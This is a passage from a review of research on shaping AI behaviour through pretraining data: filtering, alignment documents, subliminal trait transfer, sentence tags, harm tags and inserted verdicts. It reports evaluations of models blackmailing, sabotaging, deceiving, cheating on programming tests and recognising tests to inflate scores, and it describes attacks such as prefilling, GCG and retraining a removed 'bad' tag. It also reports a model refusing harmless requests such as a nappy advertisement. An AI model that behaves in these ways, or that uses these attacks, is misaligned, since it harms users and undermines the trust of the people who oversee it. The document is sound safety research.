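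On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues suspect that it answered closer to chance because it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

The filter's advantage shrank from 14 points to 4 in post-training, or to 6 with the "harmless" prompt. The alignment documents kept more of their advantage, with a lead of 22 points over the unfiltered model without a system prompt. The model trained on misalignment documents throughout ended up better than the unfiltered model, while the model trained on them only in midtraining stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that the better result may be related to the finding that early exposure to toxic text can make toxic behaviour easier to remove later, but this doesn't explain why the timing mattered so much.

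Further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left the misalignment rates roughly unchanged. But training on narrowly harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, made all the models tested broadly misaligned, including the one whose training data included alignment documents. This resembles the toxicity results in the last section, where a few examples were enough to bring out behaviour that filtering had made rarer.

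The alignment documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points, and the filter lowered it by about one point. Those averages don't measure how much knowledge of AI the filter removed. A model without that knowledge might be worse at AI research or at recognising another system's misbehaviour.

### How closely the questions resemble the documents

Each alignment document retells a test scenario and paraphrases the preferred answer. A model could do well on the test by learning which answer goes with which scenario, without acquiring a disposition that would affect its behavior in other scenarios.

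Tice and colleagues' main reply is the Textbook set of questions, on which alignment documents lowered misaligned choices from 40% to 6% even though none of the documents were based on those questions. This rules out simple memorisation of questions and answers, but the trained model may still have learned a narrower lesson about this style of question, since the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on overlapping topics, such as deception and oversight.

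Their experiments with fiction strengthen the objection. In one, the training data included 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new special token. The researchers then prompted the model to act as that character instead of as an AI assistant, aiming to give it a persona free of whatever it had read about AIs. (Later work uses special tokens for the opposite purpose, to confine bad behaviour.) For a second collection, they added friendly AI companions to public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*.

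Both did much worse than the scenario documents. The special-token model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, but it had also trained on filtered data, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

One probable reason is that the stories are less dense, since most of a story goes to plot, scenery and other characters. The special-token stories average about 12,000 tokens and the rewritten novels about 169,000, against roughly 740 for a scenario document. A small model may also fail to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a question about sabotage. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario documents may have done better mainly because they resemble the test. They have not yet compared stories and articles written from the same scenarios, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

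### A larger model and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on as many misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so it would not obscure the documents' effect.

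On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained with the alignment documents did best of the three and the one trained with the misalignment documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models made far fewer misaligned choices. The differences were even smaller on the Textbook questions.

The order did not hold on seven tests of chat behaviour, which included deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The model trained on alignment documents and the one trained on misalignment documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The alignment model did better on blackmail, and the misalignment model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the model trained on neither set. In tests where the model acted as an agent,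 for example by attempting programming tasks that it could only pass by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI therefore reproduced the original result on tests that resembled the documents, but found little sign of it elsewhere. Tice and colleagues ran no agentic tests because their models were too weak to attempt them, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Oddly, some models in both studies behaved better after training on documents about misbehaving AIs. OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document makes the issues more salient to the model, so that later training works better. They also say such documents may make a model better at recognising tests, which could improve its scores without improving its behaviour.

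The negative result may depend on what the documents contain and what training follows them. In May 2026 Anthropic reported training models on 41 million tokens of documents about a model's specification, the written statement of how it should behave, then fine-tuning them on examples of aligned behaviour. This produced less agentic misalignment than fine-tuning alone at every number of examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000. OpenAI's models received no such examples, and the examples may be what connects a description of good behaviour to a model's own actions. Tice's group has also moderated its position, writing in *announcing geodesic research* that alignment pretraining "is not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training.

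### Traits in text that shows no sign of them

Filtering by document, span or token assumes that someone can identify the text responsible for a behaviour. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this assumption can fail, in an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model with the statement that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats. The student then says "cat" much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

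Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student shared a base model. According to their theory, if two models start from the same weights, a training step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between two model families in either direction.

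The condition is not absolute. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer, though much weaker, between small models that differed in initial weights, training data, size or architecture. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every control model, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and under one point when they shared neither initial weights nor the order of their training data.

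The effect is also sensitive to the training method and the system prompt. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the system prompt from training, and in 13% when the test left that prompt out. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

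In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) study a setting closer to ordinary practice. They made two versions of one teacher model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained student models on these answers, using different base models from the teacher's. One student avoided harm in 59% of test scenarios after training on the cautious teacher's answers and in 31% after training on the other's. Transfer from a second family of teachers was weaker and less consistent.

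### Whether a disposition sits in particular tokens

In these experiments, much of the signal is in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Masking the loss at those positions removed most of the transfer in the number experiments. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a trait changes the probability of each token in a sequence, and found that five tokens accounted for about 70% of the total change.

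Tang and Yen applied the same kind of masking to their correct answers, leaving the divergence tokens, about 2% of positions, out of the loss. This reduced the gap between the two students from 27.7 points to 19.6 for one model and from 23.5 to 9.5 for another, while masking random tokens did not consistently reduce it. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) masked only the first divergence token in each example and found that the student still acquired some of the trait, and acquired more as the amount of data grew.

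A content classifier could not have found these divergence tokens, because many are ordinary words. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other teacher's. Finding the tokens required running both teachers over the same text. A developer filtering the web has no such pair of models, and people wrote much of the text. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a disposition can pass through text without visible signs, but not how much of a model's behaviour arises this way.

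Stories and articles about AI show the AI's disposition, but the evidence is spread across the document. "It copied the file to another server" can describe a routine backup or an escape, depending on the surrounding text. Readers may learn only pages later whether the AI is the villain and whether the author approves. A classifier would need that context even to label a single sentence.

No published study appears to have tried a span-level or token-level version of Tice and colleagues' filter. The closest work is by Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical knowledge. They found that a model was easier to train later to refuse medical questions, without also refusing ordinary ones, if they had removed tokens rather than whole documents. This is some reason to expect that a model would respond better to post-training if the filter left some text about AI in its training data. But the result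 may not carry over, because medical facts are easier to locate in text than dispositions are.

A sentence-level filter could mask the loss on descriptions of an AI misbehaving and keep the surrounding discussion, including most of the podcast excerpt. It would also have to handle documents like Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, many of which describe a tempting misaligned action before the AI rejects it. Deleting those descriptions would leave the AI refusing an unspecified action. With loss masking, the descriptions would stay in the model's context, but the model would be trained to predict only the refusal.

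## Good and bad tags on sentences: the 2023 comparison of training objectives

Loss masking keeps unwanted text in the model's context but doesn't train the model to produce it. Tagging trains the model to produce that text after a label, so that a developer can later ask for the other kind of text. Earlier work, such as that of Keskar and colleagues in 2019, had put control tokens at the start of whole documents. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced conditional pretraining as an alignment method by putting these tokens before single sentences and lines of code throughout pretraining, to make models write less of what people object to.

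Korbak and colleagues kept the unwanted text because filtering had reduced earlier models' ability and diversity, and because large models tend to retain what they have learned, which makes unwanted behavior hard to remove by fine-tuning. Their experiment is tiny by current standards. The models had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the compute-optimal amount for that size. The experiment is still useful because it compared six training objectives on the same three tasks.

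### Three tasks and their scorers

For each task, an automatic scorer gave every sentence or line a misalignment score, where higher is worse. The reward R in the formulas below is the negative of that score.

The toxicity task scored each sentence by its probability of being toxic, as estimated by Detoxify, a classifier of rude and abusive comments. The training data were 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other text.

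The task on personally identifiable information used the same collection. Its scorer, Scrubadub, looks for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, and the score was the number of hits per character. Scrubadub also counts the names of people, places and organisations, so a mention of Paris could worsen a model's score.

The third task was to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide. The data were 1.5 million Python files. A standard checking tool counted style violations line by line, and the score was the number of violations per character. Whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it, so the line is not an entirely natural unit here.

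### Six objectives

| Objective | Unit of the decision | What happens to unwanted text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | the model learns it like any other text |
| Document filtering | document | the whole document is gone |
| Tagging | sentence or line | the model learns it after a "bad" tag |
| Unlikelihood | sentence or line | the model learns to give its tokens a lower probability |
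| Reward-weighted regression | sentence or line | it counts for less |
| Advantage-weighted regression | token | it counts for less, by an amount that varies within the sentence |

The filter averaged the scores of a document's sentences and dropped the document if the average exceeded a threshold. For toxicity, the threshold was 0.00078, so low that one insult with a score of 0.98 would get a document of 1,000 sentences dropped, even if the other 999 scored zero.

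Unlikelihood training applied the loss described in the first section to every token of a flagged sentence and the ordinary loss to all other tokens. Its toxicity threshold was also 0.00078, so the objective trained the model against sentences that almost no reader would find rude.

The two regression methods come from reinforcement learning, where they let a system learn from recorded behaviour of mixed quality. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the ordinary loss on every token of a sentence s by

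w(s) = exp(R(s) / β)

where β is a constant that the researchers choose, and a smaller β makes the weights differ more. For toxicity they used β = 1. A harmless sentence then has a weight close to 1, and a sentence that is certainly toxic has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37. By the argument in the first section, a positive weight changes the frequency the model aims for in proportion, so this setting could reduce toxic sentences by a factor of about 2.7 at most.

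On the other two tasks, β was 10 and the weights hardly varied, so the objective was almost the same as in ordinary training. For example, a 50-character sentence with one email address has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998.

Advantage-weighted regression compares the reward with what the model expected. A small extra output, the value head, predicts at each token j what reward the current sentence will get. Calling that prediction V(j), the weight is

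w(j) = exp((R(s) − V(j)) / β)

The model trains jointly on the weighted loss and the squared error of V(j). Suppose a sentence has a reward of −0.98 and β is 1. At the first word, the value head might predict −0.02, which gives a weight of 0.38. Halfway through, when the sentence has begun to sound like an insult, it might predict −0.5, which raises the weight to 0.62. The weight therefore varies from token to token even though the whole sentence has one reward, and it is lowest where the insult is still hard to predict.

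### A tagged passage in training and sampling

Tagging needs only a threshold and two new tokens. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* names the tokens "good" and "bad", though the released toxicity model, *hungry_saha*, uses "aligned" and "misaligned". On the toxicity task, a sentence counted as "good" only if its score was no higher than 0.00056. In comments on a LessWrong post of the same title, the researchers explained that they used cautious thresholds, under which only about the safest 5% of sentences were "good". For personal information and Python style, the threshold was zero, so any detected personal information or style violation made the sentence or line "bad".

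Suppose a document contains three sentences with these scores:

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Tag placed before it |
|---|---|---|
| The bus was late again. | 0.0004 | good |
| The driver is a complete idiot. | 0.98 | bad |
| I got home at seven. | 0.0009 | bad |

The last sentence is harmless, but it misses the threshold.

Training then uses the ordinary loss on the whole sequence, including the tags. After the sentence about the bus, the model learns to predict a "bad" tag, which trains it to predict when unwanted text will begin. It learns to write the insult after that tag, and the insult has the same weight in the loss as any other text. Finally, it learns to write the sentence about getting home with the insult and all three tags in its context.

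To generate text, the researchers prompt the model with the marker for a new document and a "good" tag. After writing the first sentence, the model would normally produce another tag, most likely "bad", since most sentences in training had that one. The sampling program prevents this by setting the probability of both tags to zero, so the model begins its second sentence without a tag.

The model has seen that situation in training, because the researchers left a random 1% of sentences untagged. But they did this to improve one of their measures of ability, which used text from GPT-3, a much larger model. That text contains no tags, so leaving out some tags in training made it less unfamiliar to the model. This slightly improved the measure, with a negligible increase in misalignment.

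Some untagged sentences were rude, so the absence of a tag does not steer the model toward polite text. The "good" tag at the start and the tone of the first sentence presumably keep the second sentence clean. This was enough for samples of up to 128 tokens, but the paper has no results for long documents. For Python, the sampling program blocked only the "bad" tag. The model could write "good" before each new line, and the researchers removed those tags afterwards.

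### Misalignment and ability

The main test was the average misalignment score of 4,096 samples that each model generated without a prompt. On toxicity, ordinary training scored 0.0141 and tagging 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering was the best or second-best method on every task, and it beat tagging on Python style. This may be because filtering keeps or drops whole files, and a programmer's style tends to be consistent across a file. Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on the other two tasks, and the two regression methods improved only slightly on ordinary training.

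The same scorers labelled the training data and evaluated these samples, so the thirteenfold reduction covers only the toxicity that Detoxify detects. If Detoxify misses some kind of insult, sentences containing it can enter training with a "good" tag, the model can learn to write them after that tag, and the test will miss them again.

The researchers measured each model's ability by the probability it assigned to text written by GPT-3, or by a code model for the Python task. Tagging offered the best trade-off between ability and misalignment on toxicity and Python style, and no other method beat it on both measures for personal information. Filtering reduced ability the most on personal information and Python style. Because the ability measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, the researchers also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight tasks from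 GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives their average scores.

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tagging | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Document filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The differences between tagging, filtering and ordinary training were small, and most were within the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. Tagging was slightly better than ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage.

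The regression methods probably did poorly on toxicity more because they made few updates than because they put low weights on toxic sentences. A model with random weights, fine-tuned on GLUE without any pretraining, scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression had apparently taught its model very little. Both regression methods used batches of 1,024 sequences on this task, while the other methods used 64, so they updated the model a sixteenth as often over the same data. On personal information they used batches of 64, and most of the deficit disappeared.

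Tagging worked less well on Python code. Every method scored below ordinary training on HumanEval, which checks whether generated programs work, and only filtering matched it when a model had 100 attempts at each problem. Tagging did no better than filtering or either regression method, and unlikelihood did worst.

### Prompts written to provoke bad text

Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make each model misbehave. They had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, write new prompts modelled on those that had worked best so far, and repeated this for ten rounds. The target model received a "good" tag, then the hostile prompt, and wrote a continuation in which it was blocked from producing the "bad" tag. It would almost never have encountered a hostile prompt after a "good" tag in training, since an insult normally follows a "bad" tag.

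Averaged over all the prompts, tagging and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged model's score stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. No method's score had levelled off after ten rounds.

Tagging looks less effective when judged by the worst single prompts. The strongest prompt printed for toxicity drew an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the tagged model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. On personal information, however, the strongest prompt against the tagged model scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the strongest against the ordinary model. The prompt used on the tagged model was a list of five email addresses, which the model presumably continued. On Python style, the strongest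 prompts scored 0.71 against the tagged model and 0.41 against the ordinary one, although that score counted violations in the prompt as well as the reply. A model that seldom produces unwanted text unprompted can evidently still copy the pattern when the prompt contains it.

### Tagging from the start or only at the end

Most developers pretrain a model in the ordinary way and correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with tagging from the start, the researchers switched ordinary models to tagged data after 50% or 90% of their training. On personal information, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with tagging throughout, 0.0018 with tagging for the second half, and 0.0023 with tagging for the last tenth. The model trained with tags throughout needed ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the score that a model switched to tags late had after one.

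In the LessWrong post, the researchers propose a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but concede that they have no strong evidence for it. A model with tags throughout also trains on two to ten times as much tagged text as a late-tagged one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from that of more tagged text. The late-tagged models were also at a disadvantage because adding two new tokens to a trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

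The comparison also provides little evidence about modern post-training. The researchers tried reinforcement learning but left it out because their results were not competitive, and they expected tagging to reduce the need for reinforcement learning from human feedback, not replace it. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes tagged pretraining as one of several layers, with fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning on top.

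Later evidence on timing is mixed. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with a package of measures that included harm tags. Introducing the package at the beginning of training worked best only when the sampling method used the tags. With ordinary sampling, introducing it 20% to 60% of the way through training was often safer. Their models trained only on safe text before that point, whereas Korbak and colleagues' late-tagged models had trained on toxic text from the start.

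### Why tagging against filtering is not a test of the unit

It is tempting to read the paper as evidence that decisions about sentences work better than decisions about documents. But the tagged and filtered models differed in three ways at once:

- The filter judged documents, while the tags judged sentences or lines.
- The filter removed what it flagged, while tagging kept it as context and as a prediction target.
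- The filter kept the best-scoring 25% of the data, and the model went over it about four times to reach the same number of tokens. The tagged model read nearly everything once.

The repetition may have mattered. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, cite an earlier finding that a model can train on its data about four times before the returns fall much. Their own experiments show that when a filter leaves less distinct text than the compute-optimal amount, repeating that text too often can do worse than one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered collection. Korbak and colleagues' whole corpus was about the compute-optimal size, so a quarter of it was well below that.

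Fang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by increasing weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting by continually shrinking a model's parameters. Korbak and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, the batch size and the constants of each objective, so their filtered models may have done worse than they could have. But repetition does not always hurt. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models kept benefiting from a small, carefully selected dataset well beyond four passes. That dataset was selected for useful text, whereas filtering out rudeness or personal names would not necessarily keep the most informative pages.

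The paper does not report training an ordinary model four times over a random quarter of the documents, which would have shown how much of the loss came from repetition. It also does not report dropping single sentences, which would have shown what the smaller unit contributes. The closest it comes to a result about the unit itself is one direct comparison, a remark that control tokens worked "substantially better" on segments than in earlier work that put them on documents, but it gives no figures.

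The comparison between tagging and unlikelihood is much cleaner. Both were applied to sentences or lines, and both used all the data, with the same learning rate and batch size. For personal information and Python style, they also had the same threshold, so they flagged the same text. Tagging reduced misalignment far more on those two tasks, so the action taken on the flagged text made a large difference when the unit and the data were held fixed. However, unlikelihood withstood hostile prompts about toxicity much better, perhaps because it trained the model against insults in every context, not only after a "good" tag.

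Filtering, which discarded three quarters of a small corpus and repeated the rest, reduced ability more than tagging did on two of the three tasks. This doesn't show that removing 5% or 10% of a very large corpus with a document filter would do the same.

### What a tag teaches the model

Korbak's thesis describes tagging as an application of Bayes' rule. For a text x,

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) × p(good | x)

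After a "good" tag, the model learns to write ordinary web text, reweighted by how likely the scorer is to label it good. Text that the scorer always rejects drops out, and the rest keeps its usual proportions. After a "bad" tag, the model learns to write the same web text, reweighted by how likely the scorer is to label it bad. Tagging therefore trains the model on all of the unwanted text, which a filter would remove.

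In the LessWrong post, the researchers present this as an advantage because the model can build its internal representations from all the data while the tag controls what it writes. They also argue that tagging avoids some risks of reinforcement learning. The model never trains on its own output, so it can't influence its training data. Its objective is still to predict human text, which they think may make it less likely to develop its own long-term goals. They offer these as hypotheses, and the paper doesn't test them.

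One worry is that somebody will use the "bad" tag. When a reader asked about this in the comments, the researchers confirmed that their models tend to write toxic text after it. They added that text tagged "bad" is not always harmful, because their cautious thresholds also gave the tag to most harmless sentences. They had not compared the model's abilities under the "good" and "bad" tags.

The same reader suggested deleting the "bad" token from the vocabulary and from the model's parameters before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover it. The researchers agreed and thought a developer could also block the corresponding direction in the model's internal activity. Another suggestion was to replace half of the text after "bad" tags with random noise to make the bad mode useless. The researchers guessed that this would also damage the good mode, because the model learns about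 language in general from both kinds of text.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can easily keep the "bad" tag away from users. In an open-weight model, deleting the tag looks like weak protection. The token's entry is a list of 768 numbers at this model size, and an attacker could use a small sample of toxic text to train a new token that does the same job, because the other parameters would still hold the knowledge that the old token elicited. The hostile prompts also drew some toxic text from the tagged model without the "bad" tag. *Steerable by Design* (2026) moves the label out of the vocabulary by conditioning each segment through a channel separate from the text. Users then have no such token to type, but the model still learns whatever text the label describes.

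## Harm tags, rewritten passages and inserted reflections

Korbak and colleagues put a tag before each sentence so it could steer what the model wrote next. Later methods also keep harmful documents in the corpus in some form, but rewrite them, scatter warning tokens through them, or add a judgement after a passage.

### The components of Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Two classifiers scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and each document kept the higher score.

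| Component | Documents | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | score 0 | only these stay in their original form |
| Rewriting | scores 1 to 3 | a language model retells the document with warnings and explanations |
| Refusal data | scores 4 and 5 | the document becomes a dialogue in which someone politely refuses a harmful request |
| Moral education | the refusal dialogues | each dialogue becomes an article about the ethical point |
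| Harm tags | harmful documents | the original text returns, with a warning token scattered through it |

The unit is the whole document throughout, even for the tags, which land between single tokens.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the passages in styles that included a podcast, a textbook chapter and a conversation between parent and child. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why any sensitive one was sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read out of context. One original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent talks about racism. The printed part of the conversation omits the city, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs, so rewriting can remove facts as well as harmful wording.

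### Scattered tags and SafeBeam

The harm tag is a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in harmful documents, up to 5% of the sequence length, and never in safe ones. A harmful document of 1,000 tokens therefore gets about 50 tags, which the model learns to predict like any other token. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would, until the first tag appears, give

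p(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × p(document is harmful)

with both probabilities depending on the text so far. The tag's probability then serves as a running estimate of harmfulness. After the first tag, which comes about 20 tokens in on average, the model no longer has to judge the text, because the tag has already given the answer away. The random placement also provides no information about which sentence is the harmful one.

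SafeBeam uses this estimate when the model generates text. It is a form of beam search, which develops several partial answers, or beams, at once. At each step, the program

1. extends every beam with several likely next tokens,
2. computes, for each extended version, the probability that a harm tag would follow,
3. discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, and
4. keeps the most probable of the remaining versions as the new beams.

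A harmful document would go 100 tokens without a tag only about 0.6% of the time, so a long stretch without tags is evidence of safety. This lowers the tag's probability for every candidate, but SafeBeam can still rank them because it only compares candidates of equal length. However, this ranking is only relative, so SafeBeam discards half the candidates even when all are harmless and keeps half even when all are harmful.

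### What each component added

After ordinary instruction tuning with some safety examples, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request in the tests. Differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives each model's attack success rate after that step (the percentage of harmful requests it complied with) and its average score on nine tests of general ability.

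| Pretraining data | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| score 0 only | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| plus rewritten documents | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | not given |
| plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| plus harm tags, with SafeBeam | about 8 | not given |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a model needs some exposure to bad text to recognise it. Each later row adds a new kind of text, so the benefit could come from how harmful passages were treated, from having more safety material in the mixture, or from both. The last row also changes the decoding method. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, so tagging in pretraining seems to have mattered.

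The average loss of general ability was negligible. Scores fell from 7.0% to 4.7% on the mathematics test and from 35.2% to 33.3% on a trivia test, but a model this small is weak at mathematics anyway.

Studies disagree on whether these methods make a model less helpful. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found no increase in refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for nappies because it involved a children's product. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that SafeLM refused 33% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's pretrained model, the rate fell to 17%, but more attacks succeeded. Much of the excess caution therefore came from post-training.

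### When to introduce the changes

The timing study by Sam and colleagues, mentioned in the last section, used the same package, with and without the tags. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers introduced the package at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, and the models trained only on safe text until it was introduced.

With ordinary decoding, a delayed start worked better both before and after instruction tuning. After benign fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% start did best. Training on safe text alone produced the least safe pretrained model. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was safest at all three stages.

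The explanation for SafeBeam is fairly convincing. The method depends on an accurate link between the tag and harmful text, and starting tagging early gives the model more practice at making that link. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these separated safe from harmful text best when tagging had begun at the start of training. But against GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply, SafeBeam worked much better on models whose tagging had begun 20% or 60% of the way through training.

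For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a stable grasp of language and facts before safety training can work, and that starting too early may teach it shallow rules. They did not test this. Another possible explanation, for the version with tags, is that an early start exposes the model to more of the original harmful text, while ordinary decoding does not use the tags attached to it.

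Every model trained on the same total number of tokens, but a model that received safety data from the beginning saw two and a half times as much of it as one that first received it 60% of the way through training. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. The results therefore can't be explained simply by more safety data making models safer, but an intermediate amount might still be best, regardless of when the model receives it.

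### Verdicts at regular intervals

Li and colleagues object that a randomly placed tag can come before the harmful words it should mark. Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, places a verdict after every segment of text. A program joins whole sentences into segments of up to 100 words, and a small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, labels each one. The program then inserts "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent", between two marker tokens. After an unsafe verdict, it also inserts an end-of-text token, and then the document continues.

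The model trains on both the text, including the unsafe segments, and the verdicts, so it learns to write a harmful passage, judge it and stop. In post-training, each example answer begins with a verdict on the user's request and contains further verdicts.

Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with verdicts in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with under two attacks, GCG and prefilling. Prefilling supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and has the model continue.

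| Model | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| no verdicts | 21.2 | 64.2 |
| verdicts in pretraining only | 22.4 | 65.5 |
| verdicts in post-training only | 4.9 | 17.7 |
| verdicts in both | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| SafeLM | 24.9 | 60.9 |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Verdicts in pretraining had no effect by themselves, but they more than halved the remaining success of prefilling when post-training used the same format. General ability and helpfulness were close to those of the model without verdicts.

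The first four models had the same token budget. SafeLM was trained on six times as many tokens and had different post-training, so its row is a weaker test of tagging against verdicts. It also ran without SafeBeam here. In a separate test, after fine-tuning on harmful answers, SafeLM complied with over 60% of requests even with SafeBeam.

A model with verdicts can still produce up to one segment of harmful text before it stops, so segment length matters. Li and colleagues tested different lengths in smaller models, with 360 million parameters and 25 billion training tokens. Compliance under prefilling was 21% with segments of up to 100 words, 27% with 200, 39% with 300 and 33% with 1,000. This is a rare comparison that changes the unit but keeps the action the same, and the smallest unit did best. But shorter segments also mean more verdicts, so the model gets more practice at judging text.

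### Filtering and rewriting in an artificial world

Li and colleagues invented a world of 10,000 drugs and 1,500 health outcomes to compare verdicts with filtering and rewriting. Telling someone what a given drug does counts as safe, even if the drug causes heart failure, but naming a drug that causes heart failure counts as harmful because it would help a poisoner. They trained small models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of statements about this world.

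A filter removed the harmful statements but left the same facts in their safe form, which models could reverse into the harmful form. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time with prefilling and 43% after benign fine-tuning. When the harmful statements were rewritten as warnings instead, these rates were higher, at 43% and 62%. A stricter filter that removed every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Adding verdicts to the data from the first filter gave attack success rates of 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions.

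These results support using verdicts alongside filtering, not in place of it. They also provide little evidence against the biology filters described earlier, which, much like the stricter filter, remove documents on a subject regardless of how the facts are presented. The rewriting template kept the link between drug and outcome, so the facts needed to answer a harmful question remained in the data.

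Verdicts are also a poor defence for open-weight models. A company that controls fine-tuning can mix in 30 of its own examples and start every answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Together, these measures reduced compliance from 21% to zero after benign fine-tuning and from 80% to 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

### Comments that the rest of the document can't see

Minder and colleagues replaced the one-word verdict with a comment of about 53 tokens. A language model wrote each comment in the first person, as an assistant reflecting on the text so far in light of a written list of values. They inserted a comment at a random position in about 10% of documents. Half of this material, by tokens, came from documents that SafeLM's classifier had scored 3 or higher, and the other half was a random sample of harmless text.

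The model trains on both the document and the comment, but an attention mask hides the comment from the rest of the document, so the model learns to continue the document as if the comment were not there. Each comment starts with a special token. Training puts no loss on that token, so it doesn't teach the model when to comment. In post-training, the same token starts the assistant's answers.

This study has the most careful data controls. Its 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, and the plain, filtered and commented runs used the same documents in the same order. The filtered run masked harmful documents in full, which was equivalent to dropping them because each had its own training sequence.

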